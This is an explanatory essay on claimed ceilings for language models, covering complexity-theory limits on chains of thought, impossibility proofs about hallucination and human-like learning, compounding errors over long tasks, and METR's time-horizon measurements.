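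| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Very short chains of thought add little because a parallel circuit can check every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 chains.

No chain length is enough to solve every problem. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that once a chain has at least as many steps as the length of the input, making it slightly longer always makes more problems solvable. For example, a transformer allowed *n*^1.01 steps can solve some problems that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to *n*. The same is true of running time on ordinary computers. In the rocket comparison, the fixed layers are therefore dead weight only within a single pass. Over a whole chain, they affect how much computing a problem takes but don't put a maximum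 on it.

Some problems require a minimum number of written steps. Peng and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer composing a long series of functions needs at least on the order of √(*n*/*Hdp*) of them. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, found minimum chain lengths for several standard algorithmic problems. Their bounds are close to the best possible for hard attention, a simplified form of attention. So on some problems, developers can make reasoning cheaper by training models to write less only up to a point, unless they change the architecture or give the model a tool.

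### Padding and loops

Chains of thought are slow because the model has to finish each token before starting the next. Researchers have studied two ways to give a transformer more computation without that delay. Padding adds filler tokens, such as dots, to the input, and looping sends the input through the same layers several times before the model answers.

Padding gives the network more positions to work on in parallel but no more serial steps. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, proved that padded transformers whose precision grows with the input length can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Making them wider, or raising their precision above the logarithm of that length, doesn't change this. So if the conjecture holds, padded transformers still can't solve the five-ball puzzle.

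Looping does add serial steps. If the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can combine the swaps in pairs as the team did, and about 20 rounds are enough for a million swaps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that with padding and somewhat more loops (a fixed power of the logarithm), a transformer can solve every problem that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most specialists think that some problems in P can't be solved that quickly in parallel. If they are right, chains of thought are still more powerful. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that such problems include simulating some physical systems and making long series of decisions, so adding parallel computation won't solve them.

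An ordinary transformer can also have more layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) describes a transformer that determines whether a path connects two points in a network. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can detect, so 18 + 2 log₂ *n* layers are enough for *n* points, and 38 layers can handle 1,024. However, the construction uses an input of roughly *n*³ tokens, or about a billion for 1,024 points. In practice, the input could become too long well before the number of layers becomes a problem.

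Looped designs are starting to move from theory into practice. One example is Parcae, which the blogger ace8 compared to a new rocket stage. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) cites others that researchers have begun to scale up for general language modelling.

### Do these limits apply to agents?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, conclude that a language model, or an agent that uses one, can't correctly carry out or check tasks above a certain complexity. A model performs roughly *N*²*d* operations on an input of *N* tokens, regardless of the task, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. In their measurements, a small Llama model always used about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems need more operations than any such limit allows. Sikka and Sikka infer that a model given one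 of these problems must either answer wrongly or be right by accident, and they count both as hallucination.

But *N*²*d* is the number of operations in a single pass, and a model runs another pass for every token it writes. One of their examples, multiplying two matrices, doesn't exceed the limit even for a single pass. The usual method takes *n*³ multiplications for matrices with *n* rows and columns, but the two matrices take up at least 2*n*² tokens of the prompt, so a single pass allows at least 4*n*⁴*d* operations, which is always more than *n*³.

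Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly, and say they "intuitively" don't expect these models to escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step of a long chain of thought is still a limited operation. But so is each step of a Turing machine, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that enough limited steps can solve any problem in P. Their second, better reason is that many tasks would need far more tokens than developers allow a model to write. But a token budget is a limit on resources, which developers can raise by paying for more compute.

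The claim about checking has similar problems. Sikka and Sikka consider an agent that has to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Without shortcuts, the agent would have to compare it with about 10¹⁷ alternatives. A standard algorithm that saves the best partial routes needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary computer can run in seconds. An agent can write that program in a few hundred tokens and run it, and the *N*²*d* budget doesn't include the program's operations. For thousands of cities, checking that a route is the shortest can become extremely hard for people and conventional software too. But many practical checks are much easier than the original task. For example, confirming that a route is under 1,000 km only requires adding up the distances.

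So the theorem doesn't establish a limit for models that reason at length or run code. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one model alone, and they mention composite systems as a possible remedy. Their argument does support a warning against relying on a quick answer to a problem that needs a long calculation.

The amount of computation a long chain of thought takes is also a good reason to give models tools. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion operations to produce one token, so tracking a million swaps in a chain of thought would take more than 10¹⁷ operations, while a short program could do it with a few million.

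### What training finds

A proof that a transformer can solve a problem shows only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. For example, soft-attention transformers can in theory compute parity in one pass, but Amiri and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that trained models need to write out intermediate steps. Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough for parity, but they trained a separate model for each input length, so no model had to learn a rule that also worked on longer inputs.

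*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that a transformer can learn a real algorithm for telling whether two points in a network are connected, but only if it is trained on the right examples. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, leading language models were almost perfect on small networks, while transformers had more trouble learning the task as the networks grew.

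The best-known evidence of this kind is from 2023, when Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplying long numbers, on logic puzzles, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. Performance fell quickly as the tasks required more dependent steps. Peng and colleagues think complexity theory explains much of this, because solving such tasks in general involves evaluating circuits, which a single pass probably can't do. That explanation doesn't work for multiplication, which is in TC⁰. In theory, a transformer with the right weights could multiply in one pass, so failures at multiplication are better evidence about what training finds than about what transformers can represent. The tests also came before developers used RL to train models to reason at length.

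The forum post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* imagines an industry that sorts lists by inserting one item at a time into its proper place. The method works for lists of any length, so sceptics are wrong each time they name a length it will never manage. But sorting a billion items this way takes about 10¹⁸ operations, while a better algorithm needs about 3 × 10¹⁰. Language models could be in a similar position if training tends to produce a large collection of memorised special cases where a short general procedure would do. Progress would then require steeply increasing amounts of computation, but there would be no hard ceiling.

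## Proofs that human-level learning or error-free answers are impossible

Some researchers have tried to prove that no training method can produce a human-like mind, or that every language model must sometimes give false answers. A sound proof would be stronger evidence of a hard ceiling than any trend in test scores, but it may establish less than it appears to, for three reasons. A limit that applies equally to human brains can't keep machines below human level. A limit on the worst case may leave typical cases easy. A limit on a model that must answer every question unaided may not apply once the model can use tools, check its work or decline to answer.

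### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from data. Her task is easier than any real engineer's because she can keep collecting error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The researchers also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so some program that behaves like a person must exist.

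The program *A* that she is looking for doesn't have to be good. It only has to satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in *s*. If people might do 2 of 100 possible things, a random choice succeeds 2% of the time, and the program must beat 2% by a margin ε. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. According to the paper's theorem, the task is intractable, meaning that no method can find such a program in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*.

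The proof links Dr. Ingenia's task to an artificial puzzle. The solver gets a set of bit strings, each labeled yes or no, and must determine whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A good learning method would solve the puzzle, since one could train on some of the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, the labels would have to be predictable. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, assuming a conjecture that most specialists accept. Under that assumption, no such learning method can exist.

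Ciphers show why the puzzle is hard. Suppose each label is one bit of the string's encryption under a secret 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can predict every label, but the labels look random without it, and trying all the keys would take about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

Van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language. They call such systems "decoys" and think their human likeness disappears under rigorous testing. They argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would also be a tractable way to make the whole.

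### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) raises the main objection. He points out that the argument changes where the data come from partway through. The examples come from human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof they can come from any source that a fast program could imitate, including a cipher. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the sources that can't be learned.

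Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by applying it to a different task. Every step still holds if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The team's best defence is that its proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary data, since a fast program must be able to generate the examples. Van Rooij has stressed this condition in public. Guerzhoy replies that the condition still allows a lot of behaviour that no person would produce. Real behaviour has structure that a learning method can exploit, such as the rules of chess in a record of chess moves. Image networks succeeded partly because their design suited the structure of photographs.

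A defender could say that human behaviour includes ciphers too, because people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper. Guerzhoy finds this reply unconvincing. If the training examples include the written working, the learning problem may become much easier. If they leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the result, so a machine that failed would be doing no worse than people.

The proof therefore fails the worst-case test. It also has trouble explaining how human brains arose. The theorem is meant to cover any means of producing a human-like system, including simulating the evolution of people or the development of a child. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if producing human-level language is intractable for every physical process, then its appearance on Earth was exponentially unlikely, unless the conjectures about intractability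 are false. Evolution's success counts against a theorem meant to cover every method, though it doesn't prove that Dr. Ingenia's method would work, because evolution had billions of years and never had to copy anyone's behaviour from examples. Tools and self-checking make no difference to the theorem, which already allows every kind of program.

The theorem's low standard also makes the team's conclusion harder to believe. Written text is a record of human behaviour, and Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 equals guessing evenly among about seven tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. That is far better than chance, although predicting text covers only a small part of what people do.

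Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, and in a 2026 article for psychologists they again described AI systems as decoys. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he hasn't proved the opposite. Human behaviour may be too hard to learn from data, but proving that would require a precise mathematical description of it, which nobody has.

### A truth built to contradict every model

Proofs about hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, set a different standard. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define it as any disagreement between a model and a "ground truth", a function that assigns the correct answer to every question. They require only that some computer program could calculate that function. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets. Here is a small version with yes-or-no questions:

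| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | yes |

The ground truth is the opposite of each answer in bold, so Model 1 is wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2 and Model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. The ground truth is also computable, because a program can find the answer to question 500 by running Model 500 and reversing its reply. Xu and colleagues conclude that no language model can learn every computable function, and that a model used as a general problem solver will therefore hallucinate.

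The mathematics is sound, but the proof constructs its ground truth to contradict the models' answers. If the list of models included a pocket calculator that adds correctly, the theorem would guarantee that it disagrees with some ground truth, but that ground truth wouldn't be addition. Likewise, the theorem doesn't show that every model must be wrong about chemistry or history, where the truth doesn't depend on what models answer.

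Nor does it show that errors will be common. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection in its title, and adds that the "innate" inevitability can't explain the problems people have with models in practice. For example, a model that was wrong on exactly one question of each length would make infinitely many errors, but it would get only about one in 10³⁰ of the 100-bit questions wrong.

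The same argument applies to people if human thought is computable, as van Rooij and colleagues assume. A person's answers can then be added to the list, and the construction will contradict them too.

A model with a search engine is still a computer program, so it belongs on the list and must fail somewhere too. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from the theorem that models can't fully correct themselves and so need outside help, such as document searches and human checks. That is sensible practical advice, but it doesn't follow from the diagonal argument.

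A larger gap between the theorem and everyday concerns is that the theorem counts declining to answer as hallucination. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but by Xu and colleagues' definition it would hallucinate constantly, because its reply would not match the correct answer. Their theorem rules out a system that answers every computable question correctly, but it does not rule out one that answers many correctly and declines the rest.

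### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, studied errors on ordinary questions instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They argue that pre-training produces such errors even when the training text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then discourages developers from removing them.

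The argument about pre-training compares writing statements with judging them. A model that gave high probability only to true statements could also serve as a judge, by accepting statements with high probability and rejecting the rest. So if the training data don't contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, a model that fits the data well will sometimes write false ones. Its rate of false statements is provably at least roughly twice the error rate of the judge built from it.

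Birthdays are a simple case because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Statisticians often use the share of items they have seen only once to estimate how many they haven't seen. The argument doesn't depend on transformers or next-token prediction.

Unlike the diagonal argument, which concerns only worst cases, this result applies to typical questions. It also applies to people in one sense, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. But both people and models can say they don't know, so Kalai and colleagues don't regard hallucination as inevitable. A program could avoid it by looking up answers in a reliable database and saying "I don't know" when it found none.

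They blame tests for many of the errors that remain after further training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday scores 1/365 of a point more on average than one that declines to answer. They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure. Search tools leave fewer facts unknown, but the incentive to guess is the same whenever a search finds nothing.

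OpenAI illustrated the effect in September 2025 with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. Both models are over a year old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. They show that a model can avoid many errors by declining. Even so, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

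Proofs about hallucination also depend on how the word is defined. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would then count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even a correct new theorem. A system could therefore be subject to a limit on hallucination in this sense and still make discoveries.

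### Theorems and patterns in the broad syntheses

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use results like these in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* to argue more generally that scaling has ceilings. They list five limits, but only the first, hallucination, rests mainly on theorems about every possible model.

| Claim | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every model gets some questions wrong | Diagonal argument | How often, and whether the questions matter |
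| No model can always tell whether a program will stop | Alan Turing's proof of 1936 | Declining to answer |
| A finite model can't store every possible set of answers | Counting argument | Looking facts up |
| Models use long inputs poorly | Analysis and tests of current designs | Training on longer inputs, other forms of attention |
| Models complete patterns where they should reason | Analysis of next-token training, and tests | RL that rewards correct results |
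| Models combine retrieved documents, or images and text, badly | Analysis and tests of current designs | Better retrieval and training |

The result about whether programs stop assumes the model must always answer yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues recognise that it could refuse to answer, but count refusal as a failure of completeness. No person has a method that works for every program either, and many everyday programs are easy to judge.

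A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Storing yes-or-no answers to every possible 50-bit question would take about 70 times as many bits if the answers had no pattern. This counting argument also applies to brains. Most subjects people study do have patterns, and for those that don't, such as telephone numbers, both people and models can use a directory.

Some of the formal claims need correction. The proof that each model fails infinitely often assigns question *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so it guarantees only one failure per model. The proof would work if it assigned the questions to models 0, then 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Another theorem requires the number of training examples for learning *m* unrelated yes-or-no facts to grow as (*m*/ε²) ln(*m*/δ), where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the permitted chance of failure.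 That is too many if the examples are always correct and each fact is equally likely to come up, because about *m* ln(*m*/δ) examples are then enough to see every fact at least once, and a model that remembers them all makes no errors.

The remaining four limits may be serious, but they depend on how developers build and train models. Mohsin and colleagues recommend remedies, including better retrieval, different attention mechanisms and training that prepares models for long inputs. If those remedies work, the limits apply only to particular designs.

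*The wall confronting large language models* (2025), by Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, relies more on measured trends. They argue that the exponents in scaling laws are so small that making models reliable enough for science is intractable. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, a tenfold cut in error takes ten billion times the resources. This describes how steeply the resources needed grow in typical cases, and it depends on fitted curves that better methods, tools or checks could change. Their explanation, that the mechanism behind the networks' learning power also makes errors pile up, is a hypothesis. They also cite a theorem by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that any large enough dataset contains patterns that arise from its size alone. Human scientists face the same problem and deal with it by testing a pattern on new data.

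*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that no model can capture, partly because past averages are a poor guide to how such systems will behave. But people act successfully in the same surroundings without an exact model, so lacking one doesn't by itself show that machines will do worse. Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the common reply that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. That disagreement is about physics and the nature of thought, and no existing theorem settles it.

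In a 2026 survey of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many depend on whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. He puts Yann LeCun's argument about world models in this group. A large enough network could represent how the world works, so the dispute is over whether it would learn to do so from training on text.

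## Errors that add up over long tasks

Yann LeCun has another argument against language models, which needs only one line of arithmetic. In talks from 2023 onward, he supposed that each token a model writes has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If these errors are independent of one another and the model can't repair them, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

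(1 − *e*)^*n*

This probability shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem. The same reasoning applies to an agent that must complete *n* steps of a task.

### Small error rates and long tasks

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, and 1,000 steps in about 4 of every 100,000 attempts. An agent with an error rate of *e* per step has an even chance of completing about 0.69/*e* steps without a mistake, which is 69 steps if the error rate is 1% and 693 if it is 0.1%.

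The formula looks more hopeful when the error rate is falling, because cutting errors to a tenth makes tasks ten times longer feasible. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would appear only as a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%. In the rocket equation, by contrast, multiplying the mass ratio by ten adds only a fixed amount of speed.

How much this helps depends on how much compute it takes to lower the error rate. Suppose the error rate fell as fast as removable loss does in the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, by 34% for each tenfold increase in compute. Each tenfold increase would then let agents complete tasks about 50% longer, and tasks ten times longer would take about 400,000 times the compute. That is a very large increase, but task length would have a hard ceiling only if the error rate could not fall below some minimum. If that minimum were 0.01% per step, for instance,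 no agent could have an even chance of finishing a task of more than about 6,900 steps. LeCun's formula gives no reason to expect such a minimum.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success in half of attempts. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and observed that agents often seemed to have more trouble with stringing actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps, which is what we'd expect if small errors were adding up.

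| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

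The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. The last is second-hand, from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which attributes it to a report in The Information on an update that METR published in November.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months for models released from 2019 to 2025. Since 2024 it has doubled roughly every three to four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update, which is about tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had reported the same annual rate after the January revision, and its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. Faisal's figure shows no slowdown by November.

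Growth this fast is hard to explain by better next-token prediction alone. Together, extra compute and better algorithms have been equivalent to increasing compute roughly fifteenfold each year. If error rates had followed the removable loss, that would have lengthened the tasks agents can complete by only about 60% a year. RL, chains of thought and tools must account for much of the growth, either by preventing errors that remained after pre-training or by helping agents recover from them.

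The longest horizons are also the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, had few very long tasks and had often guessed the human times for them. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do most of the tasks. By May, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. But its staff still see a problem, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

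Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of METR's trend may overstate progress, but this finding makes the later part more impressive.

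### The gap between 50% and 80%

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, and time horizons are much shorter at 80%. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. On the same early set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours.

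In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation that uses LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, as measured by the time a person would take. Its 50% horizon *h* is then a half-life, and it completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

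Under this model, agents look far from high reliability on long tasks. The 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 12-hour half-life could do ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability and one-minute tasks with 99.9%. For tasks of a given length, adding another nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires a half-life about ten times as long. That would take about two years at METR's original doubling time, or about one year at the recent pace.

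Ord found that his curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own did, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it didn't fit the human results. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded over 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, in which case current AI would have a real weakness. Ord also suggested that the human curve may flatten because METR combined results from people of different ability, and the weaker ones drop out of the successes first.

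### Do agents become safer as they go?

Ord withdrew the constant-rate model in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on." The 80% horizons above also suggest a declining rate, since they are at most about a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, and a constant rate would make them about a third as long.

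Zhao shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from METR's curves. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a 10% risk, and the risk never changes during a task. Success would average 63% on ten-minute tasks and 27% on one-hour tasks. If every task carried the same constant risk, 63% success at ten minutes would imply only 6% at an hour. Nearly all the one-hour successes come from the easier kind of task, but someone who saw only the averages would think agents became more reliable as they worked.

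Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of 30-minute tasks should both succeed about as often as one run of hour-long tasks. If both succeed more often than that, the risk rises during a task. Zhao found this rising risk for the five leading models in METR's first data release, the opposite of what Ord had concluded. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also depends on a long task behaving like a short one that continues, and METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Zhao therefore allows that human time may just be a loose measure of difficulty.

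The same data provide simpler and stronger evidence against the idea that agents' failures are random slips. Zhao cites an analysis of sets of repeated runs, each by one agent on one task. In 83% of these sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% or so expected if runs were independent. So an agent's failures are often concentrated in particular tasks, which it fails on every attempt, while it completes others every time.

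### When earlier mistakes cause later ones

A more direct way to study compounding is to make the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only by making mistakes in carrying out the plan.

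Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. LeCun's arithmetic therefore also gives reason for hope, because a difference in accuracy too small to notice on one step became large over many. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow when it isn't slowing.

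They also found that accuracy on each turn declined as a run went on. To see why, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. Models made more errors when the record already contained errors, and this happened in bigger models too. LeCun's formula therefore underestimates the chance of failure for these models, since one mistake makes the next more likely. But models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer largely avoided the effect, and they could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. The worst compounding therefore occurred when models answered without a chain of thought, a practice developers had already begun to replace.

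### A million steps without an error

LeCun's other assumption, that errors can't be repaired, is weaker. A coding agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. A check that catches nine in ten errors before they do harm has the same effect as cutting the error rate tenfold.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applies this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Even an agent that got only one move in 10,000 wrong would have practically no chance of finishing unaided.

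The team divided the work so that each call to the language model handled a single move. The model received the current position and a description of the strategy, but not the history, which might contain earlier mistakes. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. The system made all the moves correctly.

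Voting works so well because the chance of a wrong decision falls exponentially with the lead required. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), a required lead of *k* votes gives the right move with probability

1 / (1 + (*e*/(1 − *e*))^*k*)

With an error rate of 1%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four raises that to 99%. The lead needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

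The method depends on conditions that most work doesn't meet. Somebody has to know the strategy and be able to divide the task into small steps with recognisable right answers. The model also has to give the right answer more often than any other. Even in this simple puzzle, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which the team attributed to different answers sharing the same errors. A short conventional program could have solved the puzzle in seconds. The experiment refutes the claim that a system built from unreliable steps must fail on a long task, but it doesn't show how many useful tasks people can divide this way.

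### Reliability ceilings that depend on the task

Some tasks don't have a single right answer to vote for. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses information theory to define a ceiling for each task:

*R** = *I*(*X*; *Y*)/*H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the target output before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose the target could be any of eight equally likely outputs, which is three bits of uncertainty, and the prompt narrows them to two. The prompt has removed two of the three bits, so the ceiling is two-thirds. No model of any size or design can do better by this measure, because the missing information isn't in its input.

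Majumdar distinguishes the part of the shortfall that more context could remove from the part that is permanent. Arithmetic and fully specified programs have no shortfall. More tests may remove it in medical diagnosis, and a search may remove it in factual questions. In creative writing, some of it is permanent because the best output depends on the reader's taste. As evidence, he compares benchmarks on which the leading models' scores have converged. The top scores on these benchmarks are nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks.

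This limit is real, but it can't keep AI below human level, because a person with the same prompt lacks the same information. It also doesn't limit quality, since a good poem that differs from the reference poem counts against *R** even though no reader would call it an error. Like the proofs about hallucination, the theorem is strict partly because of how failure is defined.

Majumdar also examines how errors build up over an output of *L* tokens. If every token has at least a probability ε of taking the output beyond what the task tolerates, the chance of an acceptable result is at most

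γ(*L*) *e*^(−ε*L*)

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and γ(*L*), which is at most 1, accounts for the harm that earlier errors do to later tokens. This is a more general version of LeCun's argument, and it keeps his assumption that later tokens never undo an error. Majumdar then relaxes it by adding a perfect checker that inspects the text from time to time and corrects it. An early error then does damage only until the next inspection.

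He expects checking to work better for code than for poetry. Most of a program's tokens depend on others nearby, so a checker can find a missing bracket at once, whereas a word in a poem may prove wrong only at the end. The intuition is reasonable, but his formal bounds don't establish that errors spread more slowly in code. They allow exponential decline in both cases, and he notes that it can never be faster than exponential.

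### Reliability in real research work

METR's tasks are close to the favourable end of this range, since software can score all of the original ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes them a poor guide to real jobs. He cites differences that METR itself lists, including that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake. An agent can start again after deleting a test file, but it may not be able to recover a customer's deleted records. METR's horizons therefore measure reliability on tasks where mistakes are unusually easy to repair. METR's November update included more open-ended work, and the results were weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

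In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for agents on its researchers' real tasks from January to July, and the technology writer Ramez Naam read them as flat. In OpenAI's next report, the November edition of *Research acceleration*, estimated success on tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. These figures make it hard to call the year as a whole flat. OpenAI made the estimates itself and revised its method between the two reports, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

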